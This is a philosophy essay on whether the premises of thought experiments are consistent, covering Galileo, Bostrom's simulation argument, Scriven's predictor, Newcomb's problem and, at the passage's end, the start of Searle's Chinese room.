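# When the premises of thought experiments about minds are consistent

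## What it means for the premises of a thought experiment to conflict

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone sets up to work out what would follow from it. Physicists, economists, theologians and philosophers use them, often where a real experiment would be impossible, too expensive or wrong to carry out. Many of the best-known ones in philosophy are about minds, such as a scientist who knows everything about colour but has never seen any, a person who splits in two like an amoeba, or a machine that predicts every choice. Whoever sets up the case chooses its premises, and may choose ones that cannot all be true together, or that cannot be true alongside something readers still assume without noticing. This risk has little to do with how far-fetched the case is. If the premises conflict in either way, conclusions drawn from the case have no support, unless it was meant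 to expose the conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual procedure as visualising a situation, letting it run or carrying out some operation in it, seeing what happens, and drawing a conclusion. To check whether the premises are consistent, it helps to separate the stipulations, the background assumptions and the conclusion. A *stipulation* is something the author tells readers to take as true for the sake of the argument. A *background assumption* is an ordinary belief that readers keep, usually without mentioning it, while they reason about the stipulation. The conclusion is what the author draws from the two together.

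In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a colour scientist called Mary knows everything that physics and the neurosciences could tell her about colour, but has spent her life among black, white and grey things. One day she sees a red tomato. Jackson concludes that she learns what it is like to see red, and therefore that there is more to experience than the physical facts. The thought experiment explicitly stipulates Mary's complete physical knowledge and colourless upbringing. Readers also assume, among other things, that her eyes still work normally after such a childhood and that a first sight of red teaches anyone something. Problems tend to arise from these background assumptions because nobody could list them all.

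### Consistency

In *A Systematic Account of the Argumentative Role of Thought Experiments*, Mørch and Søvik (2024) count a theory as consistent when its elements do not contradict each other. They distinguish consistency from how closely the elements connect and how much the theory covers, so a consistent theory can still be a poor one. Likewise, premises are consistent as long as they can all be true together.

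The stipulations of a case conflict with the background assumptions readers bring to it if some statement and its denial both follow from the two sets together. Neither set needs to contain a contradiction of its own. For example, an author might stipulate that a man has lost all his knowledge and then have him answer a question in French. These stipulations don't contradict each other, but together with the ordinary belief that anyone who answers a question in French knows some French, they imply both that he knows some French and that he knows none. Dropping any one of these three claims restores consistency, but logic alone does not determine which one to drop.

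In standard logic, anything follows from premises that contradict each other. Suppose the premises imply both P and not-P. From P one may infer "P or C", whatever C is, and from "P or C" together with not-P one may infer C. The same two steps yield not-C. So a reader who derives a striking result from conflicting premises has learned nothing, because the opposite result can be derived the same way. Nobody reasons like this on purpose. In practice, different readers rely on different premises and reach opposite answers, each with an argument that looks sound.

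### Galileo's tied stones

Sometimes the contradiction is the whole point. The standard example is a passage in Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), which Michael Fowler, in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, reproduces in English. The target is Aristotle's view that bodies of different weight fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights, so that a body ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, first gets the Aristotelian Simplicio to agree that each falling body has a natural speed which only force or resistance can change. Simplicio also agrees that if one joins a fast body to a slow one, the slow one will hold the fast one back and the fast one will hurry the slow one along. Then Salviati joins a large stone that falls with a speed of eight to a smaller one that falls with a speed of four. The beliefs in play are these:

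1. Of two bodies, the heavier falls faster.
2. A pair of joined bodies falls at a speed between the speeds of its two parts.
3. Two stones tied together make one body, heavier than either.

The second belief implies that the pair falls at a speed of less than eight, while the first and third together imply that it falls faster than eight. If speed is strictly proportional to weight, as Aristotle held, the large stone weighs twice as much as the small one and the pair should fall at a speed of twelve.

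The thought experiment stipulates only two stones and something to tie them with, which nobody can object to. The contradiction must therefore come from the background beliefs, and Galileo uses it to reject the first. Simplicio looks for another way to resolve it, saying he cannot see how the small stone could add weight without adding speed. Salviati answers that in free fall the small stone does not press on the large one, just as you cannot strike someone with a lance if he runs away as fast as you charge. In effect, Salviati re-examines the third belief. The pair is heavier on a balance, but the added weight does not push the large stone down as they fall.

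The contradiction refutes less than most retellings suggest. Galileo restricts the case to bodies of the same material, and El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, argues that the restriction is essential. Around 1590, in an unpublished manuscript, Galileo had already used the same argument while holding that speed depends on *specific* weight, meaning weight for a given volume. That view produces no contradiction. When two bodies are joined, their total weights add up, so total weight cannot be proportional to a speed that falls between the two original speeds. Specific weight can be, because the joined body's specific weight also falls between the original two. The case of the joined stones therefore rules out total weight as a cause of differences in speed, but not specific weight. Galileo needed further arguments, decades later, to conclude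 that all bodies would fall alike in a vacuum.

The philosopher of science John Norton finds a *hidden premise*, an unstated claim the argument needs, in the step from "Aristotle is wrong" to "all bodies fall equally fast". The premise is that speed depends on weight alone. In a note to *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* (1996), Norton imagines making the slower body from thin gold leaf, in the form of a parachute, and attaching it to a nugget. The two together fall at a speed between their separate speeds. There is no contradiction, because a nugget of the same total weight would have a different shape.

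### Where errors hide

Galileo's case fits Roy Sorensen's general account of thought experiments in *Precis of Thought Experiments*. Sorensen holds that one can rewrite every thought experiment as a stylised paradox, a small set of propositions that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The official aim is to refute one of them, which he calls the source statement. He allows for two patterns. In one, the author shows that something the source statement rules out is possible. Edmund Gettier's cases work this way. They describe people who have a justified true belief but lack knowledge, which would be impossible if knowledge were justified true belief. In the other pattern, the author shows that things that seemed compatible are not, as when someone asks whether an all-powerful God could create a stone too heavy for that God to lift.

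If Sorensen is right, the most likely mistake is to reject the wrong member of the set. Every member looks plausible, or there would be no paradox, but the story usually draws suspicion to one of them.

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument told as a vivid story, often with unstated premises. It can therefore go wrong only through a false premise or a bad inference. He supports this with pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite results. At least one in each pair must contain such an error, and he thinks it should always be possible to find it, though perhaps not easily.

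The best worked example is in Norton's *On Thought Experiments* (2004). A long rod is cut from a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly its own size. In empty space, the rod drifts towards the slot at a slant, with the two parallel throughout. According to special relativity, a moving object is shorter along its direction of motion. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it has shrunk and passes through easily. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot has shrunk and the rod cannot get through. These conclusions contradict each other. Norton writes the reasoning out in numbered steps and finds the fault in an unstated assumption, that the view from the rod is the same as the view from the plate with rod and slot exchanged. In fact, the change of viewpoint also rotates the two objects, so that if they are parallel in one view they are at an angle in the other, and a rod can pass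 through a shorter slot at an angle. Both views then agree that it passes. The premises did conflict, but the false one was this unstated assumption, not the more obvious candidate, the claim that moving objects shrink.

Tamar Szabó Gendler disputes that such cases are only arguments. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), she holds that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same information could not. She and Norton agree that a contradiction does not by itself show which belief to revise. Their dispute matters less for checking premises than it might seem, because even someone who thinks the story adds something can write down its premises and check whether they are consistent.

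### Four faults

Premises conflict most plainly when two of them contradict each other. For example, an author might stipulate a machine that correctly announces in advance what each person will do, and also a person who always does the opposite of what the machine announces. Such a contradiction is obvious when the two premises are stated together, but much harder to notice when the author introduces them pages apart or implies one of them with a word such as "perfect" or "all-knowing".

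More often the stipulations are consistent with each other, but one of them contradicts a background assumption that readers still hold. Mary's story may be an example. In Daniel Dennett's retelling, she is shown a bright blue banana instead of a tomato. She says that someone is playing a trick on her, because bananas are yellow and she knows enough about the physical facts of colour perception, namely all of them, to tell that this one isn't. If Dennett is right, complete physical knowledge is incompatible with the assumption that everyone learns something from seeing colour for the first time, and Jackson's readers had accepted both. Jackson would answer that Mary could never have learned what red is like from physics, in which case there is no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people resist Dennett's ending more than Jackson's, though that may only show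 how firmly they hold the assumption.

An *underspecified* case has a different defect. Readers can fill in the missing details in several ways, which lead to different answers. Conflicting premises entail both C and not-C, whereas an underspecified case entails neither. One example, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a person who splits like an amoeba. Whether she is still alive afterwards may depend on details that are missing, since the description fits both a case where each half wakes up with all her memories and one where only one half does and the other wakes up blank. Kathleen Wilkes, a critic of such cases, thought that nobody would know what to say on meeting one.

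Norton gives a cleaner example from outside the study of minds, the lift of an infinitely large helicopter rotor that is not turning. If an ordinary spinning rotor's radius is doubled and its speed halved, it moves twice the mass of air at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. Repeating this forever slows the rotation towards zero without changing the lift, and the limit is a motionless infinite rotor with all its original lift. But a rotor that starts at rest has no lift, and doubling its radius forever gives a motionless infinite rotor with no lift. The problem seems to be that the words "an infinite rotor at rest" do not specify which of these limits is meant.

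Finally, a premise can be *self-undermining*, which means that if it is true, it takes away the evidence for believing it. The case for such a premise fails, but the premise need not contradict anything and may even be true.

### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the most discussed candidate for a self-undermining premise in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He assumes that a computer running the right processes in fine enough detail would be conscious, then estimates what a technologically mature civilisation could do. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform about 10^42 operations a second. Simulating the entire mental history of humankind might take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. Even the upper figure is a millionth of what the machine does in one second.

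From there the argument is short. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at the human level that reach this mature stage, f_I the fraction of those that care to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs. Then the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

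Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred reaches a posthuman stage (f_P), that one in a hundred of those is interested in simulating its ancestors (f_I), and that each interested one runs a million simulations (N). The product is 100, so f_sim, the fraction of people who live in simulations, is 100/101, about 99 per cent. Because N could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one. He then uses what he calls a bland principle of indifference to turn the fraction into a degree of belief. Someone who knows that 99 per cent of people like her live in simulations, and has no information about which group she belongs to, should be 99 per cent confident that she lives in one.

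The difficulty is that the figures rest on physics and engineering, which people have learned by observing the world around them. If that world is a simulation, they have observed simulated physics, and the computers running it may obey different physical laws.

Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, then the underlying reality permits simulations, it contains at least one, and the third alternative is true. If we are not, then the evidence is reliable and the original reasoning holds. In either case, one of the three alternatives is true.

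This reply is neat, but it depends on an ambiguity in the third alternative. Bostrom states that alternative in words as the claim that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, but in his formula it is the claim that nearly *everyone* with experiences like ours is living in one. The fact that we were in a simulation would not guarantee that nearly everyone like us was. Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, points out that the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person, in which case there would be very few simulated people. On his reading, the reply establishes a weaker result with four alternatives: either I am in a simulation, or one of the original three holds.

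Birch argues that the weaker result no longer determines how confident anyone should be. His analogy is a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If I know only that 60 per cent of people carry it, I should be 60 per cent confident that I do. But suppose I also learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If I am a carrier, I can't rely on the figure I was given, and if I have some reason to think I am not, I should go by that reason instead of the figure.

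He also lays out the original argument in a form that Sorensen would recognise, as three claims that cannot all be true:

- *Good Evidence*: science supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- *Impoverished Evidence*: my evidence supports no claim that would count for or against my being in a simulation, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.
- *Parity of Evidence*: I know the facts about my own body at least as well as I know the limits of computation.

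Bostrom needs Good Evidence for his figures and Impoverished Evidence for the principle of indifference, so he has to deny Parity. Denying it would be reasonable if people inside and outside simulations were equally well placed to learn what real computers can do. Birch sees no reason to think they are, since simulators could give one observer the appearance of powerful computers without building any.

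David Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that if we are in a perfect simulation, most of our beliefs are still true, so the hypothesis does not lead to general scepticism. That may well protect beliefs about hands and tables, but it gives less support to a premise about the computers outside the simulation, and on this point Birch seems to have the stronger argument. Bostrom's three-way claim remains a serious one for anybody who accepts the physics as it appears. However, a person who concludes from it that she is in a simulation has weakened her grounds for believing the figures she used to reach that conclusion.

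### Inconsistent, false, unrealistic, impossible

People dismiss thought experiments with several similar-sounding criticisms that call for different repairs. Most stipulations are false, but that is no objection, since the author only asked readers to suppose them. A false background assumption is more serious. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge there; if it bounces back, something that takes up space beyond the edge must have stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge, and inferred from this that it is infinite. That last step assumes that anything finite has an edge. The assumption is not contradictory, but it is false, so the repair is to correct it. A circle, for example, is finite, yet someone moving along it never reaches an end.

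Calling a case unrealistic or impossible can mean that it fails any of three standards. A situation is *logically possible* if no contradiction follows from its description. It is *physically possible* if it is also compatible with the laws of nature, and *practically possible* if people could also bring it about with the technology, money and time they have. Each standard is stricter than the one before. Bostrom's mature civilisation has most of the abilities that one can currently show to be consistent with physical laws and with limits on material and energy. On his estimates, a computer with the mass of a planet meets that standard, but it is not practically possible because nobody can now build one.

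The standard a thought experiment has to meet depends on what its author wants to prove. Friedrich Nietzsche argued that everything that happens must eventually happen again. Georg Simmel replied with an example, which Sorensen recounts, of three wheels that turn for ever on a single axle at the rates n, 2n and n/π. Because π is irrational, the wheels never return to their starting position. The example works even though no real axle turns for ever, because Nietzsche's argument was supposed to show that recurrence was *necessary*, and a single logically possible exception is enough to block it. If Simmel had wanted to show that some actual machine would never repeat itself, he would have had to deal with friction.

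A supposition can break the laws of nature without producing a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Such a universe is physically impossible, but one can reason coherently about whether stars would have formed there, provided that one first removes the real law from B. If the real law stays in B, then S and B contradict each other. Similarly, one can suppose a mind whose signals cross its brain faster than light and work out how it would function, as long as no later step of the argument relies on relativity.

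## A perfect predictor and a person who wants to defy it

A machine that correctly announces every choice and a person who always defies its announcements cannot both exist. She has to know a prediction to defy it deliberately, but the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping predictions secret is not enough to remove the contradiction, because she may be able to work them out for herself. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) concludes that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows, and even if exact laws govern everything.

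### Scriven's argument

Scriven began with predictions that fail because people learn of them. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record lets him know that she expects another accident, and he may then drive more carefully. Such cases do not threaten predictability, because the agent could have kept her opinion to herself. A person can also frustrate a predictor by choosing with a random device, such as a coin. If there are n options, the predictor's chance of being right falls to 1/n. But this only makes the person as unpredictable as the device. Scriven wanted a stronger result that relied on neither announcements nor chance.

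He imagines a predictor who has a body of information about someone who must choose between two or more options. Later writers call this second person the *avoider*. Scriven sets three conditions:

1. The avoider chooses rationally and is able to take any of the options.
2. Surprising the predictor is worth more to him than any difference between the options themselves.
3. He knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about his choice before he has to make it.

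Suppose that the information correctly implies that he will take option A. By the third condition, he can work this out too, so he knows what the predictor expects. By the second, he would rather surprise the predictor, so he takes a different option. This contradicts the supposition, so either the information contains an error or it does not imply any particular choice.

One reply is that the avoider is perfectly predictable, since he will do the opposite of whatever the predictor expects. Scriven answers that a third person who reasons this way is also making a prediction, and the avoider may know what she knows and want to defy her too. Nor does it help the predictor to work out an answer and then reverse it, because however often he does so, he must end with a final prediction, which the avoider duplicates and defies.

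Scriven did not think he had refuted determinism, in the sense that exact laws govern what people do. Someone could still fully explain the choice afterward. The avoider also doesn't have to be human, since a programmer could easily give a computer the same aim.

### The hidden premise

In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that a predictor's failure shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if he had everything a predictor could have. Otherwise it shows only that this predictor was not good enough. The predictor must therefore know all the relevant data and laws, calculate without error, and be able to do enough calculation to finish. To duplicate the prediction, the avoider must meet the same three requirements. Scriven states the avoider's requirements but not the predictor's, and so never asks whether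 both sets can be met at once.

The predictor and the avoider can both have the necessary knowledge and accuracy, but the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, which depends partly on the avoider's own calculations, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's calculations. Scriven's argument works only if some pair of amounts of calculation lets both of them finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the *Compatibility Premise*.

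A numerical example shows how it can fail. Let p be the amount of calculation available to the predictor and a the amount available to the avoider. Suppose that each needs at least one unit more than the other has:

p ≥ a + 1

a ≥ p + 1

Together these imply that p ≥ p + 2, which is impossible, so the predictor and the avoider can never both finish. Either can win by having more units than the other. If the avoider has 10 units, a predictor with 11 can finish but the avoider cannot, so he never learns the prediction and it comes true. If the avoider has 12, he can finish but a predictor with 11 cannot, so the predictor has to guess.

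The fact that each side's needs depend on the other's does not by itself make the requirements incompatible. Suppose that each needs five units plus half of what the other has:

p ≥ 5 + a/2

a ≥ 5 + p/2

Now p = a = 10 satisfies both, and p = a = 20 satisfies them with five units to spare on each side. The examples differ in how fast the needs grow. Each extra unit on one side requires a full extra unit on the other in the first example, but only half a unit in the second. Lewis and Richardson compare this with an arms race, in which two countries may or may not be able to reach a pair of armament levels that satisfies both.

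The Compatibility Premise is easy to overlook because the sentence "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. It might mean the first two of these statements together, or it might mean the third:

- For every avoider, there is a possible predictor who can do enough to finish.
- For every predictor, there is a possible avoider who can do enough to finish.
- There is a possible predictor and a possible avoider who can each do enough to finish against the other.

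Lewis and Richardson accept the first two premises. The third, the Compatibility Premise, does not follow from them, just as "every whole number has a larger one" does not imply that two numbers can each be larger than the other. Without the third premise, Scriven can show that for any given predictor, some possible avoider would defeat that predictor, but not that a single possible avoider would defeat every predictor, which is what he wanted to show.

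Lewis and Richardson say they can find no reason to accept the premise, and they treat the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. Scriven could object that this begs the question, but there is an independent reason to reject the premise if the avoider's choice follows from the data and the laws. A predictor who knows all the data and laws, makes no mistakes and finishes his calculation must have the right answer. If the avoider also finishes his calculation, he makes that answer wrong. So they cannot both finish, and requirements like those in the second example could not describe such a pair, even though they are arithmetically consistent.

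*Free Agency and Determinism* discusses a more recent computer science result that supports the same conclusion. The physicist Seth Lloyd considered programs that must decide within a time limit T. One program can predict all their decisions, but any such general method must sometimes take longer than T. An avoider who has to reproduce that method step by step therefore runs out of time in those cases. This is similar to the first example, where each side needs more than the other has.

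### An avoider with no limit

Scriven might try to do without the Compatibility Premise by stipulating an avoider who can do any amount of calculation and puts off his choice until he has finished. No finite amount of calculation would then be enough for the predictor, because the avoider could always make him need more.

Lewis and Richardson answer that if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. Suppose both are, and neither stops until he has finished. If one finishes, the other can eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise is true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes. The new stipulation therefore requires an avoider who can calculate for ever, not just one whose limit could be as high as anyone likes. Lewis and Richardson deny that this is possible even in principle.

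A simpler problem is that an avoider who calculates forever never chooses, so there is no choice that the predictor has failed to predict. Scriven's own third condition rules out this case, because it requires the avoider to finish calculating before he has to choose.

### Predictions that the predictor must reveal

Most later writers change the case so that the amount of calculation no longer matters. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. Such a *counterpredictive device* is easy to build and involves no chance. Even a predictor with unlimited knowledge, time and computing power cannot enter a correct prediction. If red is 0 and green is 1, the box responds to an entry of P by turning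 on light 1 − P. A correct entry would require P = 1 − P, so P would be one half, which isn't one of the options.

Lewis and Richardson's objection does not apply to this version, because the box does not have to duplicate any calculation. But the conclusion is weaker than Scriven's, because the box defeats only the predictions that someone enters, whereas Scriven claimed that even secret predictions could not be reliable.

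In 2010, the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued that the difficulty arises because the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, sets out their three conditions: the predictor belongs to the same universe as the system, the system learns of the prediction, and the system then acts against it. If any one condition fails, the conflict disappears. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions had no effect on anything inside it, could work out both what the predictor would enter and which light would follow.

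It is not obvious that the observer has to be so remote. A bystander who sees someone enter "red" knows that the green light will come on. So does the person who entered it, if she knows how the box works. Her belief is correct even though her entry is wrong. The following stipulations therefore cannot all be true:

- The predictor is always right about which light will come on.
- It always enters what it believes.
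- The box always turns on the other light.

A perfect predictor could meet a box like this, provided that it lied or refused to make an entry.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts that a correct entry is logically impossible, and says that the puzzle is therefore not really a paradox. He still asks what would prevent a being that knew all the laws, and the complete state of the universe at some earlier time, from working out the right answer and entering it. Ismael answers that nothing inside the universe could have this knowledge. Deterministic laws fix what happens next only given *everything* that exists, and however many local facts the predictor has collected, it might have missed an object that will change the outcome. Special relativity strengthens the point because nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be affected by things that no earlier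 observer in the same place could have received a signal from.

Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael herself proposed earlier. It relies on a view called Humeanism, on which laws of nature summarise everything that happens rather than make it happen. The box's behaviour then helps determine what the laws are, so a predictor with such a box in its future could not already know them.

According to both solutions, the predictor lacks some knowledge. They may help explain why no predictor could know everything, but they aren't needed to explain why this one fails with the box. A child who understands the box and knows nothing about the rest of the universe cannot enter a correct prediction either, and no further information would help her. Ismael's other point seems to explain the failure better. The prediction helps cause the event it is about, so the predictor would first have to predict its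 own prediction, and each new answer would change the outcome.

Such effects are negligible when people forecast the tides in New Zealand. They can be large in stock markets and in elections, where a published forecast influences who turns out to vote. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) examines how such predictions change people's beliefs and therefore their behaviour.

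### The halting problem

Victor Gijsbers, another philosopher, connects the puzzle with a theorem by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a tester existed, one could write a second program that runs the tester on its own code. This second program would run for ever if the tester predicted that it would stop, and stop if the tester predicted that it would run for ever. The tester would be wrong either way, so no such tester can exist.

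The second program is an avoider like Scriven's, because it finds out the prediction by running the predictor's method. Takács reports that Gijsbers concludes that it makes no difference whether the predictor is inside or outside the universe. If something inside the universe can carry out the predictor's method, it can use the method to defy the prediction, and anyone who relies on that method will fail.

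This also shows what happens to Lewis and Richardson's unlimited avoider. Suppose someone runs the second program with an actual tester that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. Either answer about the second program would be wrong, so the tester calculates forever. The second program waits for the answer and never stops.

Rummens objected in 2024 that Gijsbers's example is an artificial mathematical construction that tells us little about people. But the example closely fits Scriven's original case, where the avoider works out the prediction for himself. It fits the box with two lights less well, because once someone has made an entry, anyone can work out which light will come on. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many particular programs are easy to predict, so the theorem doesn't support Takács's conclusion that no deterministic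 system can ever be predicted.

A theorem by the physicist David Wolpert shows that two devices cannot each be able to infer what the other concludes, and it does not depend on computers. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* explains why. If they could, one could be set up to reproduce the other's conclusion while the other was set up to deny the first's, and some conclusion would have to equal its own denial. The proof assumes that any set-up of one device can occur together with any set-up of the other. This too is an assumption about what is jointly possible, but here it is stated.

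### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the best-known thought experiment about prediction, the chooser wants money and has no particular wish to defy anyone. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) included a long letter in which Nozick restated the case and discussed readers' answers.

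One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours. If it expected you to take only the second box, it put the million there. If it expected you to take both, or to decide by some random event, it left the second box empty. You know all this, but you do not know what it predicted.

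| Your choice | It expected you to take both | It expected you to take only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take only the second box | $0 | $1,000,000 |

One argument compares the average payoff of each choice. Suppose that the being is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Those who take only the second box receive $900,000 on average. Those who take both receive $1,000 nine times out of ten and $1,001,000 the tenth time, which averages $101,000. On this argument, people should therefore take only the second box. Taking only that box has the higher average payoff as long as the being is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

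The other argument starts from the fact that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. If the million is in the second box, taking both gives you $1,001,000 instead of $1 million. If it is not, taking both gives you $1,000 instead of nothing. Because you are $1,000 better off with both boxes in either case, decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one.

Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Philosophers more often choose both. The encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 per cent of them chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

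Seventeen of the 148 readers rejected the problem itself. Thirteen called its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that the predictor could not exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction. Some argued that choices almost certain to match a prediction are not free, so the predictor's accuracy conflicts with the assumption that you have a genuine choice. Nozick found this hard to defend, since the predictor appears to predict the choices themselves.

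### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010) make a more precise charge of inconsistency in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* They argue that the two recommendations belong to two different games, which nobody can play at the same time. Gregory Benford, a physicist like Newcomb, had often discussed the problem with him.

Let y be your choice and g the being's prediction. P(y, g) is the probability that a particular choice and a particular prediction occur together, and P(g | y) is the probability of the prediction given the choice. The rules of probability allow two ways of writing the first in terms of simpler factors:

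P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations are always true. Wolpert and Benford call someone who takes only the second box Fearful and someone who takes both boxes Realist, and the two disagree about who controls which factor. Fearful uses the first equation and assumes that the being controls P(g | y), which is its accuracy, while you control P(y), which is how likely you are to make each choice. Under that assumption, your best policy is to take only the second box.

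Realist uses the second equation. The being controls P(g), and with it the chance that the million is there. You control P(y | g), and because you do not know the prediction, you set it to the same value whatever the prediction was. Taking both boxes is then best, because it adds $1,000 for any value of P(g).

To see why these cannot be combined, suppose that the being is 90 per cent accurate and that you are equally likely to take both boxes or only the second. The four combinations have these probabilities:

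| | Expected both | Expected only the second |
|---|---|---|
| You take both | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| You take only the second | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The chance that you take both is 0.45/0.50, or 90 per cent, when the being expected you to take both, and 10 per cent when it expected you to take only the second. Realist requires these two chances to be equal. For a being with accuracy α, they are equal only if α² = (1 − α)², which means that the being is right only half the time.

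If you are certain to make one particular choice, this contradiction disappears, but another replaces it. The chance that the million is there is 10 per cent if you are certain to take both boxes, and 90 per cent if you are certain to take only the second. Your policy therefore determines P(g), which Realist had said was up to the being. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem does not specify which game you are playing, and that it has a definite answer once you specify one.

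### Is it only the old dispute in new notation?

The mathematics is sound, and people do make the mistake it identifies. Some of Gardner's readers planned to resolve firmly to take only the second box, so that the being would detect their resolve, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. They relied on the being's accuracy but assumed it would fail to predict their final choice.

But people who recommend taking both boxes need not make this mistake. As Nozick points out, someone who accepts the dominance argument expects to leave with only $1,000. She agrees that predictions match choices, but denies that this gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind, since her choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Her reasoning follows *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, whereas *evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what one should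 expect on learning that one had done it.

Nozick supports the causal view with a story about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease and was certain to pass on the gene for it. That gene also produces a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice of career is evidence about who his father is, but does not affect it.

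A similar structure fits Newcomb's problem. Suppose that a state of your brain, s, exists before the being makes its prediction, and influences both the prediction and your choice:

P(y, g, s) = P(s) × P(g | s) × P(y | s)

Half of all people are in a state that leads them to take both boxes, half are in a state that leads them to take only the second, and the being reads the state correctly 90 per cent of the time. All of these premises can be true together. An evidential reasoner compares an average of $900,000 with an average of $101,000 and recommends one box. A causal reasoner holds the contents of the box fixed and recommends both. They agree on every probability in the model and still disagree about what to do. (They also disagree about the prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy, for much the same reason.)

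So Wolpert and Benford seem to be wrong that the two principles conflict only when someone is careless about the probabilities. They count it in favour of their analysis that nothing in it changes if the being makes its "prediction" after your choice, or even watches you choose. But a causal reasoner's answer would change. If the being watches her choose and then fills the box, taking only the second box brings about the million, so she would take only that one. Their analysis treats this as the same problem, and so leaves out the point on which the two sides differ. The analysis does more than restate the dispute, but its Realist claims that choice and prediction are independent, which is a weaker position than the one causal decision theorists defend.

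Wolpert and Benford's two games conflict at any accuracy above one half, so Nozick's stipulation that the being is only *almost* certainly right does not answer their argument. The stipulation does help against critics who say that a perfect predictor would need information from the future. Wolpert and Benford also call accuracy irrelevant. It is irrelevant to whether the games conflict, but it can change which choice a player should make. If the being is right 50.02 per cent of the time, taking only the second box yields $500,200 on average and taking both yields $500,800. Fearful and Realist then both take both boxes, although they are still playing incompatible games.

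The stipulated accuracy can still conflict with an assumption about the chooser. Suppose that she can duplicate the being's calculation before she chooses and, like Scriven's avoider, cares more about defying it than about money. If she finds that it expected her to take only the second box, she takes both, and if it expected her to take both, she takes only the second and leaves with nothing. The being cannot predict her choice accurately if both of them finish their calculations. With such a chooser, the story is consistent only if she cannot calculate enough to discover the prediction in time, and how much either of them can calculate is not specified in the usual version.

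## Rooms and lookup tables: cases that leave out the quantities

Scriven's argument failed because he never asked how much calculation the predictor and the avoider would each need. Two of the best-known thought experiments about machine understanding also leave out quantities. In one, a man follows written rules, and he would need thousands of years for each word. In the other, a machine looks up its replies in a table, which would be far too large for the observable universe.

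### The Chinese room

In the first case, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules to choose which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the characters he receives are questions and the ones he returns are answers, which eventually become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle says that he would still not understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks.

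His target is a view he calls strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his case roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
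3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The most common answer, the "systems reply", is that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The man is now the entire system, and he still does not know what any of the characters mean.

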